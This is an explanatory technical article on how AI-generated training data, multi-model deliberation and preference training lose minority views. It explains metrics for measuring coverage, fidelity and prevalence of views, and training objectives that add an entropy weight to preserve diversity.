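# Techniques for keeping diversity in AI-generated data and AI deliberation

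## How AI-generated data and AI discussion lose minority views

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. These models now produce synthetic data, which is text or other data that developers use to train or test models. Developers also have groups of models discuss a question and report a conclusion. In a deliberation loop, one or more models read earlier answers, including their own, and revise them over several rounds. Synthetic data and deliberation loops both tend to drop minority views, which are positions held by only a small share of the reference population. The reference population is the group of people whose views the output should represent, such as the voters of a country or the members of a profession.

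### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Two runs of the same question can thus produce different views. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, describes the possible outputs as a tree. Each branch is a text the model could produce, and multiplying the probabilities along the branch gives the probability of the whole text. A view can be in the tree but never appear in the answers that anyone reads.

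The probabilities come from two phases of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across web pages, books and other documents, often trillions of tokens, adjusting its parameters to make what people wrote more probable. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and suit human preferences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), this usually means showing the model examples of instructions with good answers, then tuning it on judgments of which answers are better. The textbook also describes a loop for producing synthetic data. A generator writes a large pool of examples from a small seed, a filter selects among them, and a new model trains on the selection and can become the next generator.

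### Three ways to lose a view

Suppose 60% of people hold view A on a question, 30% hold B, 8% hold C and 2% hold D. We can make the generous assumption that a model has learned these shares exactly and gives each view with the matching probability.

Even this model can lose D through finite sampling. A single answer misses D with probability 0.98, so 100 independent answers all miss it with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. A model that trains on such a sample cannot learn D from it. C is missing from only about one in four thousand samples of this size. In general, a view with share p is missing from M draws with probability (1 − p)^M. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) uses this formula to build a theory of what happens when models train on model-generated text. Riis stresses that random sampling is not biased against rare items, so D's expected share of the sample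 is still 2%. But the actual share varies widely, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points at 100 draws. This problem is easy to fix by drawing more answers, since 149 draws raise the chance of getting at least one D to 95%.

Sharpening changes the distribution itself, making common answers more common and rare answers rarer. A simple way to imitate it is to square each share and rescale the results to add up to 100%. A then has about 78.8%, B 19.7%, C 1.4% and D 0.09%. At these shares, 100 draws miss D about 92% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3,400 draws, up from 149 before sharpening. Squaring a second time leaves D with about one answer in a million. Post-training often shifts real models in this direction, though not by exact squaring. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended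 requests and found that the answers to a request already read like paraphrases of one another after the first stage of post-training. Their further tests suggest that the tendency is latent in the pretrained model.

The third kind of loss can happen without bad luck or a distorted model. Suppose 60 of 100 participants start with answer A, 30 with B, eight with C and two with D. In each round, every participant reads three answers drawn at random from the group, adopts any answer that at least two of the three share, and otherwise keeps their old one. The expected shares are roughly 72%, 25%, 2.7% and 0.4% after one round, and 83%, 17%, 0.3% and 0.02% after two. By then, the expected number of participants who hold C has fallen from eight to less than one. Participants move toward the majority because they mostly see its answer, not because anyone has given a reason for it. Adding participants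 would not change the expected shares.

Groups do not always converge on the view that most members held at first, however. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held beliefs on four contested topics from an online debating forum. In every round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their beliefs and returned a summary. The range of opinion shrank on all four topics, and the groups settled near one end of the scale. On one topic the average belief rose from about 0.5, the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, to around 0.9, which would have looked like a strong consensus to anyone who saw only the final round.

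### Training on model output, again and again

Synthetic data compounds these losses when each model learns from the output of the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the outcome model collapse. The rare items in the tails of the distribution disappear first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original. (Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few typical answers, and it can occur in a single model.) *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews eight definitions of model collapse from earlier work, including any increase in error at all. The definition that matters for minority views is the disappearance of tail data.

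Suppose each generation copies the previous one perfectly, except for chance in which answers it draws. A view that gets no draws cannot return, so the number of views can only fall. Shumailov and colleagues show that the process must end with a single view, and that each view's chance of being the one left equals its original share. In the running example, A has a 60% chance of ending up alone and D has a 2% chance. With 100 draws per generation, D has about a 70% chance of disappearing within ten generations, long before only one view remains.

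Their experiment repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on the previous generation's continuations of Wikipedia text. Over the generations, the output became concentrated on sequences that the original model had rated likely, but it also included errors that the original would never have made. When 10% of the original data stayed in every round, performance fell only slightly. The continuations came from beam search, which looks for high-probability text instead of drawing at random, so the experiment probably mixed some sharpening with the finite sampling that the theory describes.

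*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) separates the two more cleanly and measures how much human data it takes to stop the decline. The main test used a very simple model that predicts each word largely from the two before it, trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Le counted how many of the rare words in the first training set were still present after twelve generations. With purely synthetic data, 20% survived. Adding fresh human text in every generation raised survival to 49% when it made up 10% of the data, 75% at 30%, and 86% at 50%. When every past dataset stayed in the training pool, all the rare words survived. A calculation from word frequencies alone, with no fitted parameters, predicted the mixed and purely synthetic results to within three percentage points, so finite sampling accounts for practically all of the loss in this model.

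Why does 10% of human text rescue nearly half of the rare words, when on its own it contains only 15% of them? Le's answer is that a word has two routes into the next generation. Fresh text supplies it with probability φ; failing that, copying passes it on with probability σ, provided that the last generation had it. In the long run, the share of rare words that the chain holds settles at

φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ).

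If φ is zero and copying is at all imperfect, this share is zero. Any steady supply of human data makes it positive, because lost words can come back. The same holds for views. If D has vanished and ten of every 100 answers come from people, D has an 18% chance of reappearing in each generation.

Keeping all the old data looks better still, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports several studies in which accumulating real data, instead of replacing it, mitigated collapse. But Le's 100% is almost true by definition, since a word stays in a dataset if nobody deletes it, though it may become very rare. If a pool starts with 100 human answers, two of them for D, and gains ten batches of 100 from the sharpened model above, D's share drops from 2% to about 0.3%, and a model that trains on the pool will learn the lower figure.

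Filters that favor typical text make the loss worse. Le repeated the test with OPT-125m and added sharpening to the training loop by keeping only the half of each generation's samples that the model rated most likely. After ten generations, 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when the filter kept a random half and only sampling caused losses. Riis makes a similar distinction in theory between drift, the effect of chance, and selection, the effect of the rule that decides which texts get published. Selection can also preserve structure that drift would erode, if the rule rewards quality or novelty rather than resemblance to existing text.

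It is uncertain how far these results apply to today's largest models. The experiments above used tiny models, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes the conditions under which collapse appears in large-scale training as still being researched. Counting words is also an imperfect way to measure views. *Position* (2026), a paper on the risks to low-resource communities, notes that marginalized viewpoints are often in the same low-probability regions as rare dialects, and expects collapse to reduce the range of models' output more than its coherence. That seems right, but a dataset could keep every word that the supporters of D use and still lose their argument, so word counts probably understate the problem.

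### Why the loss matters for long-run deliberation

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out which kind of future is best before committing to one. The value of this period, which Ord calls the long reflection, depends on which views are still available to the people reflecting. If AI models prepare the arguments, summarize the debate and train their successors on the summaries, a view could disappear early without anyone having rejected it.

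The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case against losing minority views in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues in chapter 2 that a minority opinion may be true, and that whoever silences it assumes their own infallibility. A minority opinion that is false as a whole may still contain part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even when the majority is entirely right, people who never have to answer a serious opponent come to hold their opinion as a prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it. In the running example, this last point gives even the supporters of A a reason to want D in the record. Mill also argues that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, not only from their own teachers, which bears directly on models speaking for other people.

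The argument has limits. Mill was writing about suppression by law and public opinion, not about views lost by chance in sampling, and nothing in the chapter requires D to keep exactly 2% of the answers. Some rare outputs are also errors rather than minority views, so a technique that keeps every unusual output will keep a lot of noise. When Le tried a filter that favored rare words, more of them survived, but the model's predictions of human text got worse faster because the filter also kept the errors around those words.

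In one respect, though, a closed training loop is worse than the censorship Mill had in mind. Mill thought that a true opinion might be extinguished many times, but that over the ages someone would generally rediscover it. In Riis's model, a form that has received no draws is lost permanently once synthetic text has fully replaced the old text. Only people who arrive at their views without asking the model can then rediscover it.

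The lock-in hypothesis of Qiu and colleagues raises the worry that this source may itself dry up. "Lock-in" is their term for a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade or vanish. In their mathematical model, many users each gather noisy evidence about some quantity. A language model learns from the users' beliefs and reports a pooled estimate, which the users treat as independent evidence even though it already includes their own earlier beliefs. The same evidence is therefore counted again in every round. With N − 1 users, let λ₁ be the weight that the language model gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the language model's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group fails to converge on the truth with probability 1, however much new evidence arrives. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to exceed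 0.1. The result is less alarming for very large groups, since people may well give less weight to a summary of millions of people's beliefs than to a conversation with a few friends, and the mathematical model leaves out fact-checking.

Evidence from actual use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a public record of how people used a ChatGPT mirror site over about a year. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' own messages fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. All three times a new version replaced an old one, the trend bent downward, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed individual heavy users and controlled for other influences, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and they call the evidence early-stage. They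 also measured which concepts people bring up, not which side they take, so they could miss the loss of a minority view in a group that keeps discussing the same question.

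## How to tell a preserved minority view from varied wording

A model can write 100 different texts that all take the same position. Surface variety means differences in wording, style or detail that leave the position unchanged, and several popular measures of diversity mostly detect this kind of variety. Judging whether a technique preserves minority views requires four narrower tests.

Coverage is the share of the reference population's positions that appear at least once in the output. Fidelity is whether the people who hold a view would accept the output's statement of it. Prevalence is how often a view appears in the output, compared with its share in the reference population. Persistence is whether a view remains after further rounds of discussion or training.

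In the running example, where 60% of people hold A, 30% B, 8% C and 2% D, an output with only A, B and C includes three of the four views, so its coverage is 75%. Adding a caricature of D would bring coverage to 100%, but D's supporters would not recognize their view, so the output would fail on fidelity. An output that gave D a quarter of the space would overstate its prevalence. A report that includes D in its first draft but not in its third fails on persistence.

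Most measures describe a single set of texts, so testing whether a minority view persists means applying them again after every round. Each round should be compared with the reference population rather than with the discussion's starting views, since a discussion that starts with only one view can easily keep every view it started with.

Two samples help show what scores well on each measure. One contains 100 differently worded statements of view A, and the other contains one plain statement each of views A, B, C and D.

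### Counting words

The simplest measures compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-k divides the number of different k-word runs in a set of texts by the total number of runs. Self-BLEU averages the n-gram overlap between the texts, and researchers often subtract it from 1 so that a higher score means more diversity.

Distinct-2, the number of different two-word runs in a set of texts divided by the total number of two-word runs, takes no account of meaning. For example, "The tax should rise", "The tax should fall", "The tax should stay the same" and "The tax should be abolished" express four views, but their 15 two-word runs include only nine different ones, so they score 0.6. "Taxes ought to go up" and "We need a higher levy" express a single view but share no two-word run, so they get the maximum score of 1.

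The same thing happens with text from real models. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set described different situations, including a walk without the dog, while the other mostly rearranged the same sentence. Self-BLEU rated the repetitive set as more diverse, by 0.593 to 0.486. N-gram measures also gave high scores to sentences whose words the researchers had shuffled into nonsense. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which crowd workers wrote sets of texts with varied wording, some with varied content and some without. Human raters separated the two kinds fairly well, but n-gram measures scored both close to the maximum.

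### Measuring the distance between meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings should end up close together. The most common diversity measure based on embeddings is mean pairwise distance, the average distance between any two texts in a set. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested it along with 20 other measures. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed in the number of categories, in how evenly the items were spread across them, or in how far apart the categories were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Mean pairwise distance did much worse on Wikipedia sentences than on simulated data, and several alternatives beat it on both. They advise against using it. Graph entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and measures its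 structure, did best overall.

Mean pairwise distance changes little when a small minority view disappears. Suppose a perfect embedding gives a distance of 0 to two statements of the same view and 1 to statements of different views. The mean distance in the whole population is then 0.543, and it would fall only to 0.540 if all of D's supporters switched to C.

Real embeddings are also far from perfect at telling views apart. The categories in the Wikipedia test were topics, whereas opposing answers to one question share a topic. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) told embedding models to find arguments for or against a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models tested, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Training on pairs of opposing arguments cut this to 2%, but on another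 test set the share of arguments about the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. This was a search task, so the results are only indirect evidence about distances between statements. Still, anyone who uses embeddings to look for lost views should first check that the model separates statements for and against the same claim.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, estimates how many really different items a sample contains. The user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. The similarities between all n items form a matrix K, and the score is

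VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. When the items fall into clean groups, with a similarity of 1 inside a group and 0 between groups, the eigenvalues are just the groups' shares. Four equally common views then score 4, and a single view scores 1 however often it appears.

The scores depend on the similarity function. If it compares positions, the 100 statements of A score 1 and the four plain statements score 4. If it mostly compares topic and wording, and gives every pair of texts within each sample a similarity of 0.8, the 100 statements of A score 4.1 and the four plain statements score 1.8.

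A higher score is not always better, even with a perfect similarity function. The population in the running example scores only 2.58 because its views are so unequal in size, while a sample that omits D and is split equally among A, B and C scores 3. Friedman and Dieng designed the score to work without a reference population, so it is easy to apply to any dataset but cannot show whose view is missing.

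### Comparing the output with the views people hold

Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has meaning only in relation to a stated context. For minority views, that context is the reference population. It is not enough to sort the output into clusters of similar opinions and count them, because some of the clusters may be positions that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use two ratios that take this into account. If O_H is the set of views that people hold and O_M the set that the model produces, then

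Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

Coverage falls when the model omits a view, and validity falls when it adds one without human support. Both need a rule for when a model's statement matches a human one, and a loose rule inflates the score. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, found that a single generated sentence often matched several human perspectives because they reused words from the question. Their procedure masks those words, accepts a pair only if each sentence is the other's best match, and removes both from the pool so no sentence counts twice. They also divide the number of distinct clusters by the number of statements, which would give A's 100 statements a score of 0.01. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) instead breaks human answers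 into separate claims and checks how many of them a model covers. The models' coverage fell when users revealed their own beliefs, which a single test with a neutral prompt would not catch.

Prevalence needs a comparison of shares. Total variation distance adds up the differences between the output's share and the population's share for every view, and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

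Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the views are. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. It suits questions with an ordered scale, such as how high a tax should be.

The table below shows the scores for the two samples. The first two rows assume a similarity of 0.8 between any two texts, and the last assumes that A, B, C and D are equally spaced along a scale.

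| Measure | 100 wordings of A | One statement each of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance (topic-based) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Vendi score (topic-based) | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Vendi score (position-based) | 1 | 4 |
| Coverage | 0.25 | 1 |
| Validity | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation from population (lower is closer) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wasserstein distance from population (lower is closer) | 0.52 | 0.98 |

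The two samples score the same on total variation, and the one that contains only A scores better on Wasserstein distance. Both results are reasonable, because the four plain statements give D 25% of the output instead of 2%, which would be a serious error in a simulated opinion poll. Anyone who knows the true shares can easily correct this by weighting the four statements, but no weighting can recover B, C and D from a sample that lacks them. Coverage should therefore come before prevalence when the aim is to keep minority views.

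The distance can also be small when a view disappears completely. If an output drops D and gives its 2% to A, the total variation is only 0.02. Wu and Bodhwani describe a case where people's answers split 70%, 20% and 10% and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is 0.1, although the model has removed a view that one person in ten holds. They recommend reporting separately whether the rare answers remain in the output.

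### Comparing models with an equal number of people

A coverage score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what a group of people would score. To measure this, Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, randomly split human answers to a task into two equal samples, a reference sample and a held-out sample. They then measure how many of the reference answers the held-out answers cover. For comparison, each model produces as many answers as the held-out sample contains.

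The procedure embeds all the answers and reduces the embeddings to the dimensions that account for 90% of the variation in the reference sample. For each reference answer, it finds the distance to the 15th-nearest other reference answer. The median of these distances is the neighborhood radius. LLM Coverage (LLM-Cov) is the share of reference answers with at least one model answer within the radius. The In-Boundary Rate is the share of model answers within the radius of at least one reference answer. These two measures correspond roughly to coverage and validity, but they don't require a list of views drawn up in advance.

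The study used three tasks. The Alternative Uses Task asked for uses of a rope, the Divergent Association Task asked for ten nouns as different from one another as possible, and the third task asked for Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. Each model wrote 2,000 answers each for the rope and fan fiction tasks and 500 for the noun task. The five models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues ran them at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common) and averaged the results over 50 random divisions of the human answers.

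| Task | Models' mean coverage, temperature 1.0 | Human coverage | Best model, outermost 30% | Humans, outermost 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.495 | 0.889 | 0.274 | 0.674 |
| Divergent Association | 0.552 | 0.894 | 0.153 | 0.647 |
| Fan fiction | 0.534 | 0.885 | 0.256 | 0.620 |

Every model reached fewer reference answers than the human sample on every task, and larger models had no consistent advantage. The gap was wider among the reference answers most unlike the others. On the Alternative Uses Task, the best model reached 70% as many reference answers as people did overall, but only 41% as many among the most unusual 30%. The mean In-Boundary Rate at temperature 1.0 was at least 0.917 on all three tasks, slightly above the human rates of about 0.9. So the models' answers were nearly always things a person might write, but they clustered around the common ones.

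Drawing more answers helped less with unusual responses. When the samples from humans and from the best model on the Alternative Uses Task both grew from 200 answers to 2,000, the model's coverage rose from 52% to 70% of human coverage. In the outermost 30%, it fell from 51% to 41%, because the additional human answers covered more of the unusual responses than the model's did.

The study also found that mean pairwise distance is a weaker guide to relative coverage for some tasks than for others. Across the ten combinations of model and temperature, the correlation between the two measures was 0.69 and 0.66 on the first two tasks but only 0.35 for fan fiction. A model can therefore write stories that differ widely from one another and still miss many of the kinds that people write.

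Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of answers, without knowing their source, to check how similar answers inside the radius were. For rope uses, they called 77% of the covered human–model pairs clearly similar, against 23% of the uncovered ones. For events in the fan fiction, the figures were 32% and 11%, so a "covered" story often had a different plot. The fan fiction comparison has another weakness, since the human texts were excerpts from published stories and the models wrote complete stories on request.

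The study tested small models from 2024 and early 2025, and it examined uses for a rope, not political views. Applying the method to opinions would bring back the problem that Sparacino and colleagues found. If an embedding places "abolish the tax" close to "keep the tax", a model that states only one of them could get credit for both. The most valuable part of the study for minority views is probably the held-out human sample, which would be just as useful with a better way of matching positions.

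### Asking the people who hold the view

None of these measures tests fidelity directly. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents OvertonBench, which comes closest because the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of views considered reasonable in public debate.

The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions in their own words and rated eight models' answers to the same questions, from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"). They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software then grouped people into clusters by how they voted, so the method doesn't rely on embeddings to recognize a position. An answer covers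 a cluster when the cluster's members give it an average rating of at least 4. The score for a question is the share of clusters covered, and the overall score is the average across questions.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, and taking the best answer from any model for each cluster raised the score only to 0.687. A weighted version counts each cluster in proportion to its size. On a question about gun control with six clusters, an answer that covered only the largest cluster (61% of people) and one other (5%) would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The unweighted score is better for minority views. In the running example, omitting D lowers the unweighted score by 0.25 and the weighted score by only 0.02.

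OvertonBench also shows that a neutral tone is a poor sign that an answer covers many views. On the questions and models it shared with an earlier study of political slant, models that people had rated as more slanted tended to give answers that covered more views (a correlation of −0.41, from only seven models). A centrist answer can seem fair while leaving out the views of people on either side.

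The test may still miss very small minorities. With about 60 participants per question, a view held by 2% of people would have roughly one supporter in the sample, and a 30% chance of having none. The average rating can also hide members of a cluster who feel badly misrepresented.

Asking people is slow, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict their ratings. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but each comparison replaced the human ratings for only one model and kept them for the other seven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came seventh of eight by human ratings on the political questions, but its predicted score was the highest of the eight. An automated judge may be good enough to catch large changes during development, but its ratings are weak evidence that a particular minority would accept what a model wrote on its behalf.

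### Errors that cancel out

A model can match the overall population's answers exactly and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size answering a yes-or-no question. In the first group 80% say yes, and in the second 20% do, but a model predicts the reverse. The real and predicted totals are both 50% yes, so the total variation distance between them is zero, although it is 0.6 within each group.

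A model used to represent different groups can match the overall poll even if it swaps their views, attributing to most members of each group the opposite of what they think. Scoring each group separately would reveal the error, but dividing people more finely leaves fewer respondents in each group and makes the target noisier. Wu and Bodhwani therefore suggest reporting group sizes and uncertainty, and including questions on which the groups agree, where a model that produces false differences is repeating stereotypes.

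### When more diversity is worse

More diversity is not always better, because people sometimes agree. If 98% of a population held one view and 2% another, the population's Vendi score would be 1.1, and an output that scored 4 would show disagreement that the population doesn't have. In the study by Yang and colleagues, raising the temperature increased coverage on all three tasks but also produced more answers outside the human range. For rope uses, the average In-Boundary Rate fell from 0.971 to 0.917.

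Coverage alone is also easy to game. A model that listed 50 positions on the tax would probably include all four real ones and get a perfect coverage score, and with loose matching some of the invented positions would be counted as D. Its validity would be only 0.08 (4 of 50). This is why Wu and Bodhwani insist on reporting coverage and validity together.

However, any view missing from the human sample counts against validity as unsupported, and a small sample may well have missed D. A technique tuned for high validity could then remove the rarest real views along with the invented ones. If no respondent expressed a position, it would be better to ask more people whether they hold it before discarding it.

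## Training objectives that reward diversity

Developers who train a model on human preferences usually want it to give answers that people rate highly while staying close to the original model. The standard way of combining these goals makes rare views rarer, even when the training works perfectly.

### Why ordinary preference training sharpens

People first compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to give every answer y a score r(y). The developers then adjust the language model to maximize

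E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y. π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. E_π[r(y)] is the average reward of the trained model's answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those answers, and it is zero when the two models match. The number β sets how much closeness counts. The best possible solution is

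π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a short proof: the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), so it is largest when π matches π*.

Suppose a view has a 10% share in the reference model, and its reward is 0.2 lower than that of its only rival. At β = 0.1, its odds are multiplied by exp(−2), or about 0.135, and fall from 1:9 to about 1:66. This leaves the view with 1.5% of the answers. At β = 0.01, it would get about one answer in four billion.

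A reward model can score one answer higher simply because more raters prefer it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example in which 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% the other. Reward models usually assume that the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in reward, so the gap is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the reference model, is 0.1 and the reference model favors neither answer, the optimal policy gives the minority's answer a probability of about one in a million. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

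A KL penalty can still leave a minority's answer too rare to appear in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it only shows that each probability is above zero. If the minority's answer has a probability of one in a million, it would take about three million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

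GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the collapse is therefore what the objective asks for, not a failure to optimize it. (Reinforcement learning is training by reward.) For any two answers,

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by about 10⁴³. When two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another defect, because they want a model to give all good answers equally often. For opinions, keeping the reference model's ratios would be desirable if they matched the population's shares, but it is a defect if the reference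 model has already lost most of the minority views.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

The reward itself may favor common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a prompting method, call this typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

leaving out a noise term. Here r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, and α measures how much raters like text that a pretrained model finds likely. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

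π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

Any positive α sharpens the reference distribution by raising its probabilities to a power greater than 1. If α equals β, the power is 2. For equally useful answers, this is the same squaring that cut D from 2% to 0.09% in the running example.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure typicality, and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5 Base.

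These figures can't go straight into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues measured log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Taken at face value, they still imply a large effect, since at β = 0.1 an answer whose log-likelihood is lower by 0.5 per token would lose a further factor of about 17. A more serious doubt is that some of the apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for better prose, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear writing may be more predictable. The test also concerned typical text rather than typical opinions, and a rater might well prefer a fluent statement of D to a clumsy statement of A.

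### How much of the loss comes from pretraining

In the explanations so far, the loss of diversity comes from the training objective or the preference data. Fortier, Chen and West, who found that answers already converge after the first stage of post-training, think the cause comes earlier in training. To test this, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (the model before any post-training) on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they later tested. The tuned model still favored one image for each of four topics, such as a river for time.

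They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that the model already favored, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the outputs. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. One copy of a food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, but the model learned the sandwich metaphor from five to seven copies.

The base model could also converge without further training. When the researchers asked it only to complete a sentence, its images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request, it chose a river 87% of the time, and two other base models chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time.

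This is good evidence that post-training is not the only cause, but weaker evidence that later stages matter little. Fortier and colleagues found that these stages added only modestly to the convergence, while other experiments found large losses of diversity. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model that had already been through post-training to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. On average, 24% of the values were unique, and this fell to 9% after a further round of DPO on the model's own newly generated outputs.

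The two accounts are compatible because π_ref is one factor in the optimum and the reward is the other. After pretraining, a model can produce varied text in general but a narrow set of answers when it writes as an assistant, and preference training then narrows that set further. Fortier and colleagues studied five metaphor topics and fine-tuned a single small model, so it is unclear whether the same happens with opinions. If it does, training that is neutral between views will not be enough, because it preserves the ratios of a reference model that has already nearly lost D. The objective would have to actively raise D's probability, or the training data would have to contain D more than once.

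### Separate weights for variety and closeness

The KL penalty has two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref(y)].

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model, which is high when it spreads its probability over many answers. The other term is high when the reference model would also have found the answers likely. Ordinary preference training gives both the weight β. Slocum and colleagues give entropy a weight of its own, here called η, and the optimum becomes

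π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/η) exp(r(y)/η).

In the paper's example, raters split 80–20 between two answers. If the reference model favors neither, the trained model gives the minority's answer 0.1% of the time at η = 0.2, 5.9% at η = 0.5 and 20% at η = 1, which matches the minority's share of raters. Raising β instead would also flatten the distribution, but it would tie the trained model more closely to the reference model.

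The method can also cancel typicality bias. If the reward contains α log π_ref(y), the exponent on π_ref becomes (α + β)/η, so choosing η = α + β returns it to 1. The table applies this to the running example, treating each view as a single possible answer. β is 0.1 in every row, and α is 0.1 in the rows with typicality bias.

| Training | A | B | C | D | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
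| None (reference model) | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% | 149 |
| C and D have a reward 0.2 lower | 65.7% | 32.8% | 1.2% | 0.30% | 1,010 |
| Typicality bias only | 78.8% | 19.7% | 1.4% | 0.09% | 3,400 |
| Lower reward and typicality bias | 79.8% | 20.0% | 0.19% | 0.012% | 25,000 |
| The same, with η = 0.2 | 64.0% | 32.0% | 3.1% | 0.79% | 380 |

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a public preference dataset and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared their method with DPO at higher sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 1.4, a two-sentence story about a doctor turned into fragments of computer code. Temperature acts on one token at a time, whereas the entropy weight acts on whole answers and keeps their ranking intact. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than temperature did for all nine combinations of three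 quality measures and three diversity measures, and it beat more refined sampling methods on six of the nine. But quality declined at high η, and the best results came from values well short of proportional representation.

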